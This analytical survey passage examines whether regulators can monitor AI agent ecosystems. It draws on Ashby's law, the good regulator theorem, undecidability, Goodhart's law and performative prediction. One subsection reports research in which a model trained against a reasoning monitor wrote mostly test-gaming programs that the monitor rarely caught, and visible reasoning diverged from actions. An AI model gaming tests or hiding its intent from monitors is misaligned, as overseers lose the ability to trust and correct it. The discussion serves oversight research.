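| Proposal | 1. Enough signals | 2. Behaviour between systems | 3. A good enough model | 4. Adaptation by those monitored | 5. Measures that stand for harm | 6. Timely action | Stage |
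|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomašev and colleagues | Full records inside the market, none outside | Graph of interactions; search for collusion | Names indicators but not thresholds | Secret, changing triggers | Assumes that sudden jumps and concentration signal danger | Automatic limits and pauses | Described |
| De Mooy | Compulsory disclosure by developers | Similarity between models | Records of lineage and habits | No specific mechanism | Treats uniformity as a risk | Slow: procurement and diversity rules | Described |
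| Kolt and colleagues | Regulators keep gathering evidence | Attention to connections and cascades | Accepts incomplete knowledge | Rules that respond to new information | Leaves the choice of measures open | Early action on partial evidence | Described |
| Paz | Assumes that regulators can map dependencies | Central to the approach | Causal estimates and simulation | Simulates reactions in advance | Warns that people may pursue the category and not the goal | Tries policies in simulation first | Applied to student data; only described for AI |
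| Marín and Chaudhary | One agent's tool calls and transaction outcomes | Low coverage of collaboration between agents | Conjectures that three kinds of risk are enough | Controller that can only tighten | Treats drift as a sign of risk | Can block an action before it takes effect | Software built; examples worked by hand |
| Banerjee and Raju | Assumes access to all of one system's inputs and actions | Not among the three components | Infers hidden risks from behaviour | Updates continually, but assumes that risk changes slowly | Assumes that inferred ratings track real harm | Assumes control over data, hardware or models | Theorems and an illustrative example |

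## How good a model a regulator needs

The proposals for adaptive monitoring use very different models of the ecosystem, from RiskGate's three kinds of risk to Paz's simulated students. Premise 3 requires such a model to be good enough for choosing a response. Four arguments from cybernetics, control theory and the theory of computation suggest that no monitor could meet this standard. The mathematics is mostly sound, but every result has conditions, which people often leave out when they apply the results to AI.

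### Requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), worked out how many different responses a regulator needs. Suppose supply shocks can push the price of a car seat above normal by $10, $20 and so on up to $80. The regulator always knows which shock has occurred, but can only do nothing or suspend a $40 levy on each sale. The table gives the resulting price relative to normal.

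| Shock | Do nothing | Suspend the levy |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | +$10 | −$30 |
| $20 | +$20 | −$20 |
| $30 | +$30 | −$10 |
| $40 | +$40 | $0 |
| $50 | +$50 | +$10 |
| $60 | +$60 | +$20 |
| $70 | +$70 | +$30 |
| $80 | +$80 | +$40 |

If the regulator suspends the levy only after the four largest shocks, four outcomes remain: $10, $20, $30 or $40 above normal. No other policy leaves fewer. Within each column, every shock leads to a different price, so with two columns, at most two shocks can lead to the same price. Eight shocks must therefore lead to at least 8/2 = 4 different prices.

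Cody, Shadab and colleagues (2022), in *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence*, give Ashby's law as a formula. In simpler notation, it is

min *V*(outcomes) = max{*V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses), 0}.

Here *V* is variety, measured as entropy. When all possibilities are equally likely, entropy is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities. The eight shocks have 3 bits of variety and the two responses have 1 bit. Subtracting leaves 2 bits, or four outcomes.

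The formula depends on the proof's condition that different disturbances lead to different outcomes when the response is the same. A regulator that could fix the price by decree would violate this condition, because a single response would turn all eight shocks into one price. The formula also gives only a lower limit on the number of outcomes, which some regulators cannot reach. If the levy were $5, for example, suspending it would never bring two shocks to the same price, so eight outcomes would remain.

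A regulator also has to know which response to use. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) gives a related bound that replaces the variety of the regulator's responses with the capacity of its information channel. A regulator with eight possible responses, but only a one-bit alert to choose between them, can do no better than a regulator with two. The timing of the information also matters. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) cites Ashby's proof that regulation is at best partial if the regulator senses only the outcome and not the disturbance. A regulator that relies on incident reports is in this position, because it acts only after somebody has noticed a harm.

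The argument against monitoring then has three premises:

1. AI agents produce more kinds of disturbance than their overseers have responses.
2. The condition behind Ashby's law holds for these disturbances and responses.
3. The variety of outcomes that remains is more than good governance can tolerate.

Recent papers on AI oversight mostly focus on premise 1. In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) argue that unaided human oversight of agents fails structurally. They propose that human variety, multiplied by the gain from engineered tools, must at least equal the agents' peak behavioural variety. They call this a falsifiable design condition, but testing it would require numbers for all three quantities. Their empirical studies instead classify documented failures, software tools and company deployments. They find, for instance, that 82% of documented failures in production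 involved more than one layer of their framework. This helps show where failures occur, but it does not measure the variety of the agents or their overseers.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) uses Ashby's law to argue that a one-off audit cannot be the only oversight of a fleet of agents, because the audit acts once while the agents keep producing new behaviour. The paper describes this as a qualitative application of the law, not an information-theoretic proof. The argument is convincing even without entropy measurements, because a finished audit cannot respond to new behaviour.

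*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a measured "entropy constant" for how quickly agents become disordered over successive rounds of interaction when nothing outside constrains them. Even if this figure is accurate, a regulator could not use it to determine how many different responses it needs.

Disturbances are difficult to count. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that nobody can list all the action sequences and failures of agents, because developers build agents to be flexible. But a regulator only needs to distinguish disturbances that call for different responses. A thousand fraud schemes may all require the payment service to refuse the payment, so they count as one disturbance. The entropy of agents' behaviour can therefore greatly overstate what a regulator has to match.

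An assessment can also overstate what the regulator can do. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) takes into account how often a regulator can intervene and whether its decisions would use all its power. An agency that has a hundred legal powers but meets once a month may have no useful response to a problem that lasts an afternoon.

### Coarse models for aggregate targets

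Premise 3 is often the weakest part of the argument. If the regulator only has to keep the price within $40 of normal, all four remaining outcomes in the example are acceptable, so two responses are enough. Ashby's law limits how precisely a regulator can control an outcome, so it matters less when the goal requires less precision.

Electricity grids are a good example of coarse regulation. Operators keep a grid's frequency near its target in large part by raising generation when the frequency falls and lowering generation when the frequency rises. They do not need to know which households have switched on a kettle. They respond partly to errors that have already occurred. Such regulation is imperfect in Ashby's analysis, but small errors do little harm.

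Individual choices mostly average out in a large group. Suppose that each of 10,000 shopping agents has a 50% chance of making a purchase on a given day, independently of the others. Nobody can predict what any one agent will do, but the total number of purchases has a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of only 50, or 1% of the mean, so a regulator could plan for that total without modeling the agents' reasoning.

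The averaging fails if the agents' behaviour is correlated, as it was for the payment agents that shared a flaw. British grid operators learned to follow television schedules because millions of viewers might put the kettle on when a popular programme ended. The operators needed to know what could synchronise viewers, but did not need to understand them individually. A monitor of AI agents would similarly need to know which agents share a model or a source of instructions, even if its only task were to forecast a total.

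Chin and colleagues also argue that losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. A regulator might keep total fraud losses below a limit without being able to predict or prevent any particular fraud. This reply works for limiting a risk across a population, but not for attribution, because the father with two car seats needs to know which firm made the mistake.

### The good regulator theorem

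Poli claims that every model of a complex system is incomplete. This would be a serious problem for regulators if good regulation required a model of the whole system, as *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) appears to show. Nobody could then regulate the AI ecosystem well, because nobody can build a model of the whole ecosystem.

The theorem proves much less than this. In its setting, a system is in some state *S*, the regulator chooses a response *R*, and the two together determine an outcome *Z*. A regulator is "good" if it makes the entropy of *Z* as low as possible, which makes the outcome as predictable as possible.

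The first step is to show that all the responses an optimal regulator uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome. If they led to different outcomes, the regulator could lower the entropy by more often choosing the response whose outcome was already more common overall. For instance, if prices are normal 60% of the time and high 40% of the time, the entropy is 0.97 bits. If prices are normal 70% of the time and high 30%, it falls to 0.88 bits.

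The regulator can then drop all but one of the responses that give the same outcome in a given state. Its response now depends only on the state of the system, which we can write as *R* = *h*(*S*).

Here, "model" means only the function *h*. In the levy example, *h* assigns "do nothing" to shocks of up to $40 and "suspend the levy" to larger ones. It reduces eight states to two and contains no information about what caused the shock. If one response is best in every state, *h* does not distinguish between states at all.

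The theorem also applies only to optimal regulators that are as simple as possible. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) notes that the original version assumes perfect knowledge of the system's state, which no monitor of the AI ecosystem will have. Low entropy doesn't guarantee a good result either, since a payment service that lost every payment to fraud would have perfectly predictable outcomes.

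The stronger reading remains common. Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, say the theorem requires every good regulator to contain a good approximation of its system. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) rejects using the theorem as evidence for machine consciousness, but accepts that it shows internal models are needed. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the original paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) considers the theorem's premises very unlikely to hold in real settings.

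Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a more general result that does not assume full knowledge of the environment. They start with a set of combined states of regulator and environment from which the pair will always stay within acceptable limits. An observer can describe a regulator in a given state as "believing" that the environment is in one of the states paired with that state in the set. They prove that these attributed beliefs change consistently as the regulator receives new signals.

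Every successful regulator therefore has a model in this sense, but the model may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop. It has only one state, so the belief that an observer attributes to it never changes, but it still holds the door open. They reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers have to begin by building a model.

Wentworth argues that a regulator would need an internal model if its information had to pass through a bottleneck. For example, a monitor might have to condense a year of market logs into a short summary before it learns what the regulator will ask. If the only possible question is on which days the levy should have been suspended, the summary can consist of one bit per day. If the regulator might also ask about collusion, fraud or the effect of disclosing deadlines, the summary has to keep any information that could change one of those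 answers. As the range of questions grows, a good summary comes to resemble a model of the market.

This makes the argument more relevant to adaptive monitoring than to fixed rules. A spending cap can work with a trivial model because its purpose is fixed. When a monitor revises its own indicators and rules, no one can know in advance which distinctions it will need, so it has to keep much more information or risk discarding something it later needs.

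### When two situations leave the same record

In control theory, a system is observable if someone can work out its hidden state from its recorded outputs. A regulator rarely needs to know the whole state, but it needs to distinguish between situations that require different responses, and the recorded outputs are sometimes not enough to do so.

Suppose there are two kinds of market, each with twenty shops. In one kind, the shops' agents set prices independently, and the regulator should leave them alone. In the other, they coordinate, and the regulator should investigate. Every agent in both kinds changes its price six times a day, and the monitor receives only each agent's daily count of price changes, so it records twenty sixes for either kind of market.

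Let *q* be the probability that the monitor recommends an investigation when it receives this record. A monitor that always gives the same answer has *q* equal to 0 or 1. The monitor is wrong with probability *q* if the agents are independent and 1 − *q* if they are coordinating. These probabilities add up to 1, so no monitor can be reliably right in both situations.

Now let *π* be the probability that the agents are coordinating, given this record. The monitor's overall error rate is

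*π*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *π*)*q* = *π* + (1 − 2*π*)*q*.

The error rate is linear in *q*, so it is lowest either when the monitor never recommends an investigation, which gives *π*, or when it always does, which gives 1 − *π*. The best possible error rate is therefore the smaller of *π* and 1 − *π*. More computing power does not lower it, because the record does not contain the information the monitor needs.

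If 10% of these markets are coordinated, the monitor with the lowest error rate never recommends an investigation, so it misses every cartel despite being right 90% of the time.

Better records can solve this particular problem. If each independent agent picks its six hours at random from the 24 in a day, the chance that two agents pick the same six is 1 in 134,596. A regulator could therefore use timestamps to quickly detect agents that always change their prices together. But shops might also change prices at the same times because they share a wholesaler that updates its prices six times a day. If the rest of the records were identical in both cases, the same proof would apply to coordination and a shared wholesaler.

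The records of two situations are usually similar but not identical. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 markets are coordinated, and a warning sign appears in 80% of coordinated markets and 20% of independent ones. Then 80 coordinated markets and 180 independent ones have the sign. A market with the sign is still more likely to be independent, so the monitor can do no better than investigate none, which leaves the error rate at 10%. If the monitor has two such signs, which occur independently within each kind of market, both appear in 64 coordinated markets and 36 independent ones. Investigating only those markets lowers the error rate to 7.2%.

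People who oversee agents face the same limit. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in its details. If the father approves "buy a car seat by Friday", he cannot tell from that plan whether the agent will later enter a quantity of one or two.

Romanchuk and Bondar argue in *AI Space Physics* (2026) that such collisions will become unavoidable as AI systems grow. Suppose an observer receives at most 3 bits of information per step, while the number of possible hidden states grows by a factor of 16, or 4 bits, per step. After ten steps there are 2⁴⁰ possible hidden states but at most 2³⁰ different records. On average, each record then corresponds to at least 1,024 hidden states.

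The arithmetic is correct, but Romanchuk and Bondar acknowledge that the result holds only while hidden states multiply faster than the observer's capacity. The arithmetic also does not show that the 1,024 states need different responses. They might differ only in the wording of unused drafts, in which case the regulator can treat them all alike. To conclude that monitoring fails, we would also need to show that the record omits a difference that matters to the decision.

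### Conservative rules

A regulator can sometimes make a good decision without resolving the uncertainty. Return to the markets with only daily counts, and suppose that an undetected cartel costs buyers $1 million while an unnecessary investigation costs $50,000. With no investigations, the expected cost is 10% of $1 million, or $100,000 per market. If the regulator investigates every market, the cost of unnecessary investigations is 90% of $50,000, or $45,000 per market. Investigating every market is wrong nine times out of ten, but it costs less than half as much. (This assumes that investigations always succeed and that the regulator can afford them.)

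A safety margin can also make up for an imprecise model. If a market becomes unstable at some unknown rate between 12,000 and 28,000 offers a minute, a limit of 10,000 would be safe across the whole range. That limit would block some harmless trade, and a better model would let the regulator raise it. Under such a rule, the model's accuracy affects how much harmless trade the regulator blocks more than whether it can keep the market stable.

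However, a regulator can write a conservative rule only if it knows which direction is safe. Fewer offers per minute is probably safer. It is not clear whether banning the disclosure of deadlines is cautious, because a ban might help buyers, have no effect or hurt them. A pause in trading can also do harm if hospitals or care homes are waiting for orders. In the last two cases, the regulator needs at least a rough causal model to tell which choice is safer.

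### What no monitor can decide

Rice's theorem, from the theory of computation, seems to offer the most general argument against monitoring. It states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial semantic property. A property is semantic if it concerns what a program does, not how its code looks, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Never overcharges a buyer who is in a hurry" would be such a property, if someone could define it precisely.

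This argument assumes that governing agents requires a procedure that can decide, for every agent, whether it will follow the rules. Rice's theorem rules out such a procedure for ordinary programs. *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* (van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, 2021) extends the argument to robots, which keep interacting with their surroundings.

Their proof for robots with unlimited memory describes a robot that follows the rules while running an unrelated computation, 100 steps at a time. If the computation ever finishes, the robot switches to behaviour that will sometimes break the rules. Anyone who could always tell whether such a robot would keep following the rules could also tell whether any computation finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve.

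Real machines have finite memory, so in principle someone could run one in a fixed environment until it returned to an earlier state. This is hopeless in practice because even 300 bits of memory allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann have another proof that does not require unlimited memory. Suppose a module could always determine whether the message one robot is about to send to another obeys the rules. A designer could then build a robot that runs the module on its own next message and sends a forbidden message if the module outputs yes, or a permitted one if it outputs no, which makes the module wrong in both cases. The proof holds even if the observer has access to the robots' programs and internal data, so better coverage would not remove the problem.

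The proof shows that no module can be right about every possible robot, but it doesn't show that a module must often be wrong about the robots people actually use. The module in the proof also has to answer yes or no, never "I don't know".

A monitor that can decline to answer may be very useful. Suppose it checks a million purchases. It clears 970,000 that certainly follow the rules, blocks 10,000 that certainly break them, and refers the other 20,000 to people. It never gives a wrong answer and leaves only 2% for human review. In *AI Ethical Compliance is Undecidable*, Brennan (2023) similarly accepts that algorithms can decide compliance for some AI systems and some inputs, but not for all.

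The robot must also be able to run the module, or at least get its answer, before it acts. A monitor could prevent this by keeping its methods private or using more computing power than the agents have. It could also wait until the agent has committed to an action. If an agent with a $150 spending cap submits a $180 order, the payment service can refuse it without predicting anything. This works well for rules about amounts, but it is much harder for a rule against manipulation, because checking a finished message still requires judging its meaning.

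Yampolskiy (2020) sets a more demanding standard in *On Controllability of AI*. He holds that researchers should judge control by the worst case, a superintelligent system that improves itself, and argues that nobody can fully control such a system. If so, the best achievable result is safer AI, which he considers insufficient when the danger is existential. He also thinks multiple AI systems are harder to make safe than one.

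For many of the harms an ecosystem monitor would address, the last of these premises is false. Halving fraud is very valuable even if some fraud continues. Yampolskiy accepts that a program for playing tic-tac-toe can be fully controllable, and he leaves average cases for future work. His argument matters more for harms so severe that a single failure would be intolerable. In those cases, a monitor that misses one attack in a thousand may be useful, but relying on it alone would be reckless.

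Some systems are irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to run every step. If the ecosystem is like this, a monitor cannot forecast it in detail, but it may not need to. The total number of purchases can be predictable when individual purchases are not, and a circuit breaker only has to count offers as they arrive. Irreducibility is a more serious obstacle for Paz's proposal to test policies in simulation, because a simplified simulation might leave out the steps that determine the result. It also matters when the damage is complete before anyone can respond, because the regulator then has to forecast the event.

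### Restricting what agents may do

Restricting agents reduces how much a regulator has to understand. An agent that can choose among ten tools at each of five steps has 100,000 possible sequences of tool use, and limiting it to three tools reduces that to 243. A payment service can enforce a $150 cap without determining whether a larger order came from fraud, a misread page or a bad bargain.

Restriction is also a way around Ashby's law. Refusing a payment has the same result whatever the reason for the request, so the condition behind the law doesn't hold, and one response can deal with thousands of different disturbances. The drawback is that the cap also blocks honest purchases above it.

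Because an observer may be unable to reconstruct a system's hidden state, Romanchuk and Bondar propose governing its boundary. Every effect on the outside world would have to pass through a control point that the agents cannot bypass. The control point would allow, reject or quarantine the action, and record the decision in the same indivisible step as the effect, so that no action could go ahead unrecorded. They list eight types of channel that need this control: networks, shared files, code execution, money, deployment, communication, starting new agents and connecting to other systems.

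They would also control changes that let an agent do more later. Suppose a shopping agent installs a payment tool and obtains a password for it, but doesn't buy anything. This has no outside effect yet, so a payment monitor would detect nothing. Their rules would require approval for the installation itself. The rules are deliberately conservative, and they accept that some harmless changes will need approval too.

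The approach is strong because it works without explaining what happens inside the agent. But the list of channels must be complete, and Romanchuk and Bondar acknowledge that leaving one out voids the guarantee. Communication is hard to control even when it is on the list, because a harmful message may look like an ordinary one. The control point would then have to interpret the message, which brings back the difficulties that restriction was supposed to avoid.

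Restrictions can also make agents much less useful. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that the burden of oversight may undermine the main reason for using agents, their ability to work autonomously. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests reducing this burden by concentrating oversight on irreversible actions. Agents would ask for confirmation before high-impact actions, and people could undo actions where possible. While one action waits for approval, the agent could continue with work that doesn't depend on it. For instance, the shopping agent could compare delivery times for a pushchair while it waits for the father to approve the payment.

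The hardest question for an ecosystem is where to put the boundary. A firm can control its own agent, and Tomašev and colleagues' market would put a boundary around many firms' agents, but no one controls a boundary around the whole internet. A boundary around each agent may also miss collective harm, since each quote could be within its shop's limits even if the twenty shops' agents drift to the same high price.

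A regulator could cap the price of car seats without knowing whether the agents share a model or respond to one another. But a cap set too high would do nothing, and one set too low might lead shops to stop selling seats when supplies were short. To choose a sensible level, the regulator would need to know how much of the price comes from scarcity.

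## When the monitored systems adapt to the monitor

Ashby's law would limit a regulator even if nobody reacted to monitoring. But people and software do react, and a model of the ecosystem that was good enough in January may be wrong by June. The model can become outdated in three ways. Firms may restructure so that a rule no longer applies to them. Agents, or the processes that train them, may optimise a signal that the monitor measures, which improves the signal without necessarily improving their conduct. Or the ecosystem may drift as developers release new AI models and shoppers change their habits, without anyone intending to affect the monitor.

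These changes can be hard to tell apart in the logs. If the share of purchases that a monitor flags falls from 3% to 1%, suspicious firms may have moved out of its coverage, agents may have settled on behavior it doesn't flag, or fraud may be less common at that time of year.

### Firms that move out of a rule's reach

Many rules apply only above a threshold of size or risk. Paz argues that companies respond by breaking a high-risk system into modules, renaming it, or moving functions to another firm or country, without materially reducing the harm. He considers this a rational response to competition but offers no data on how often it happens.

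Suppose a rule requires any firm with more than 1,000 agents to send its logs to a regulator, and ten firms run 1,200 agents each. Four of the firms then each split their agents between two subsidiaries of 600. The number of agents under the rule falls by 40%, from 12,000 to 7,200, although all 12,000 are still running. The regulator also stops receiving those four firms' logs, which might have explained the drop.

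American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers split up transactions to avoid the report, which Congress made a crime in 1986. A regulator can look for similar avoidance of a rule that applies to firms with at least 1,000 AI agents by counting the firms just above and below that threshold. If 40 firms have between 900 and 999 agents and only ten have between 1,000 and 1,100, some are probably avoiding the rule, because the number of firms would not normally drop so sharply at that point. The count doesn't show whether those firms split up or just stopped growing.

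Data from before the rule would not have predicted any of this. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, made the general argument, now called the Lucas critique, about models of the economy. Such models consist of relationships estimated from past behaviour, when people made the best decisions they could under the policies they expected. When the policy changes, their best decisions change too, and so do the relationships in the model.

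One of Lucas's examples is the link between inflation and output. Suppose output rises half a percent above normal for every percentage point by which inflation exceeds what people expect. While people expect 2%, years with 4% inflation have output 1% above normal, and the trade-off looks stable in the data. If a government then holds inflation at 4% to get the extra output, the extra output will last only until people start to expect 4%. The estimated relationship described the past correctly but couldn't predict the effect of the new policy, because the policy changed what people expected.

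Lucas accepted that the models of his time forecast well over short periods. Forecasters refitted them constantly. If an equation had recently predicted too much, for instance, they lowered its constant by the average error. He argued that accurate short-term forecasts are no evidence that a model can compare policies, because refitting adjusts the model to changes in behaviour without explaining them. Similarly, a monitor that is refitted every night might predict tomorrow's fraud reports accurately and still give a regulator a wrong estimate of a ban's effects.

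### Signals under pressure

Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, in which the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a pattern found in past data is likely to collapse once policymakers rely on it to control behaviour. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind such collapses. Suppose a regulator gives shopping agents a fairness score and approves the ones that score highest.

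The regressional variant of Goodhart's law occurs even when no agent reacts to the monitor. Each score is the agent's true fairness plus some error, so many top scorers have errors in their favor. If fairness and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, agents that score 20 points above average are, on average, only 10 points fairer than the average agent. Manheim and Garrabrant note that any inexact measure has this problem.

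The extremal variant occurs when selection reaches a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Agents that answer quickly may give better service within the usual range of speeds, but the very fastest may not be checking the stock. In the causal variant, the regulator's own action breaks the link. If careful firms tend to ask buyers to confirm a purchase, confirmation is a sign of care until the regulator makes it compulsory.

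In the adversarial variant, someone with different aims exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant link it to Campbell's law, which holds that a social indicator becomes more open to corruption the more people use it for decisions. The variant covers agents or training processes that optimise a measured signal, and some restructuring, as when a firm splits up to manipulate a measure of its size. The Lucas critique fits restructuring more generally, because it requires no proxy or dishonesty, only people who revise their decisions after a policy changes. Neither the adversarial variant nor the Lucas critique describes ordinary drift.

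The harm this pressure does depends on how the errors in the measure are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple model in which the measure equals the goal plus a random error. With normally distributed errors, it finds only a very weak form of the law. But if very large errors are more common, following a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest values of the measure. A fairness score could therefore look reliable across the whole population and still be misleading about the few top-scoring agents, which the regulator would approve first.

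Car emissions are the best-known case from a regulated industry. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had sold about 482,000 diesel cars in the country with software that recognised official tests. The cars met the nitrogen oxide limit during tests but emitted up to 40 times that limit on the road, so the regulator could not have found the problem by running the same test more often.

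### Written reasoning as a signal

Many language models now write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor that reads this reasoning may catch a harmful plan before the model carries it out. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) call this one of the few practical tools for overseeing capable AI systems, but they also consider it fragile. Training shapes the reasoning to produce high-reward outputs, and the text that does this best may leave out what a monitor needs to know.

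Training a model against a monitor can make the monitor's signal much less reliable. In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write short programs against a monitor that read its reasoning. Hidden tests identified "hacks", programs that passed the tests the model could see but did not work. In the version the researchers selected for study, 86.3% of programs were hacks, and the monitor caught 1.4% of those.

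That is about 863 hacks per 1,000 programs, of which the monitor would flag 12. It would also raise about four false alarms. Someone with only the monitor's log would see 16 alarms and might conclude that the model rarely cheated. The researchers could tell otherwise because they had hidden tests that the monitor did not use. They had deliberately chosen a version that concealed its failures, so the result shows how badly such a signal can degrade, but not how often this happens in commercial models.

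The signal can also weaken when nobody is training against a monitor. Long reasoning is expensive, so developers routinely train models to reason more briefly. Anwar and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and had another language model rate the reasoning from 0 to 4. A score of 4 meant the text contained everything needed to reach the answer and a person could fully understand it. The average scores fell modestly. On a set of difficult science questions, the average dropped from 3.794 to 3.617 after 100 training steps and to 3.480 after 200. On competition mathematics, it dropped from 3.869 to 3.628.

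Other training can make reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can have this effect even when no one aims for it. The gains were much smaller when the training problems were hard. Allowing longer responses in training also tended to reduce monitorability, possibly because the reasoning became diffuse or repetitive. This is compatible with the result on shorter reasoning, because a text can be hard to monitor if it omits steps or if it buries them in other material. The length of the reasoning is therefore a poor guide to how useful it is for monitoring.

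These results suggest that a monitor's accuracy applies only to the version of the model it was tested on. Anwar and colleagues also collect examples from leading commercial systems in which the visible reasoning differs from what the model then does. A regulator who relies on written reasoning would need to retest the monitor after each significant round of training, including rounds unrelated to safety.

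### A monitor that resets its own baseline

If agents respond to the monitor's estimates, each new estimate changes the data used for the next one. This complicates the obvious response to drift, which is to refit the monitor to recent data, as the proposals that revise their own thresholds do.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence what they predict. In one example, a bank rates an applicant as risky and therefore charges more interest, which makes default more likely. If the bank refits its model to the defaults that follow, the model may become very accurate about a risk the bank itself raised.

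Let *θ* be the model's parameters and *D*(*θ*) the distribution of data that results when that model is in use. Repeated refitting means choosing the parameters that would have had the smallest average error, or loss, on the latest data, putting them into use, collecting new data and starting again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process settles on a single stable model if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

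- *ε* is the population's sensitivity. If the parameters change by some distance, the distribution of data moves by at most *ε* times that distance. (They measure this movement by how far, on average, one would have to shift the probability to turn one distribution into the other.)
- *γ* is the strong convexity of the loss, a minimum on how sharply it curves upward around its lowest point. More curvature means that a small change in the data moves the best parameters less.
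- *β* is the smoothness of the loss, a limit on how quickly its slope can change when the parameters or the data change.

Suppose a monitor follows how many offers an agent makes per hour. It defines "normal" as the average it observed in the latest period, and this baseline starts at 10. Firms let their agents make more offers when the monitor tolerates more, so that average activity is 10 + 0.5*b*, where *b* is the current baseline. Each refit then gives

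*b*ₜ₊₁ = 10 + 0.5*b*ₜ.

The baseline moves from 10 to 15, then 17.5, then 18.75, and its distance from 20 halves each time. The average minimises squared error. For squared error, *β* and *γ* are both 2, so the condition is *ε* < 1. Here *ε* is 0.5, so the process settles.

The monitor's errors shrink with every refit, and at a baseline of 20 it predicts average activity exactly. But activity has doubled, and the monitor classifies it as normal. Accounting for the firms' response when choosing the baseline would not help if accuracy were the only goal. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable model, which is the best one for the data that results from its use, from an optimal one, which has the smallest error of any model once the population has responded. In this example, both have a baseline of 20, provided that only the average changes, because the loss measures prediction error and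 does not penalize high activity.

If average activity is 10 + 1.2*b* instead, the baseline rises from 10 to 22, 36.4 and 53.7, in ever larger steps. It never settles, because average activity is always above the baseline. In reality, something else would eventually stop the growth, such as the cost of computing power.

Forecasts can also fail to settle when the monitored systems respond abruptly. A mathematical example from Perdomo and colleagues can be applied to a monitor that forecasts the chance of fraud on Saturdays. If the forecast is one half or more, fraudsters stay away, and if it is lower, they all turn up. A monitor that updates on each result then alternates between forecasting 1 and 0 forever. Legal thresholds encourage this kind of response. For example, a rule that starts at 1,000 agents gives a firm with 1,001 a reason to change that a firm with 999 does not have.

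The theorem is more useful for identifying what to measure than for guaranteeing convergence. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that convergence is not guaranteed if any one of the assumptions fails. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, which is false if agents keep learning or new firms keep arriving. Still, a regulator could estimate the sensitivity, *ε*, before automating any refits. It could raise the baseline by 2 for a random half of firms, and if their activity rose by 1 relative to the others, *ε* would be about 0.5. The estimate would be less reliable if the two groups competed.

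### What the remedies cost

A simple remedy for the drifting baseline is to compare activity with a fixed reference from outside the loop. In the first example, if the baseline stayed at 10, average activity would stay at 15, and the monitor would keep reporting that it was 50% above the reference. A compromise is to set the baseline halfway between 10 and the latest average. In the same example, the baseline then settles at about 13.3 and activity at about 16.7. Even at a sensitivity of 1.2, the baseline settles at 25 and activity at 40, although the gap between them is large.

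A fixed reference makes legitimate growth look like a warning sign. In Stein's data, downloads of agent tools grew 175-fold in about a year, so a limit based on the first month would soon have flagged nearly everything. Somebody has to decide when to update the reference, and firms will lobby for a higher one. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that monitors looking for new collective capabilities may need to follow growth trends as well as thresholds. Trends need a fixed starting point too. In the example that settles at 20, successive increases are 5, 2.5 and 1.25, so a monitor that compared each period only with the previous one would register smaller and smaller changes.

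Monitors can also keep using data from earlier rounds. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that this makes refitting settle in a broader class of problems. Earlier data helps most when the population overreacts. Suppose agents avoid hours that a monitor predicts will be busy, so that activity is 44 minus 1.2 times the forecast. Refitting to the latest round gives forecasts of 10, 32, 5.6 and 37.3, which swing more widely each time. Averaging the last two rounds gives 10, 32, 18.8, 13.5, 24.6 and 21.1, which converge towards 20. However, old data makes the monitor slower to detect real changes, and averaging would only slow the runaway growth in the earlier example.

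Changing the indicators makes it harder to optimise for any one of them. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) considers related options, including keeping measures secret, choosing among them at random, using several at once, and choosing the measure after the conduct occurs. All of these approaches have drawbacks. If a new indicator flags 6% of agents and the old one flagged 4%, nobody can tell whether conduct has worsened unless both run side by side for a while, which costs more. Honest firms may also not know what the regulator expects.

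Lucas's argument is also an objection to secret or frequently changing indicators, such as the hidden triggers that Tomašev and colleagues propose. He concludes that policymakers can forecast how people will respond to a rule only if those people know and understand it. Secrecy makes a threshold harder to exploit, but it also makes the effect of changing the threshold harder to predict. Secrecy may be justified for a circuit breaker that has to stop an attack, but it makes less sense for a rule whose effects the regulator wants to evaluate a year later.

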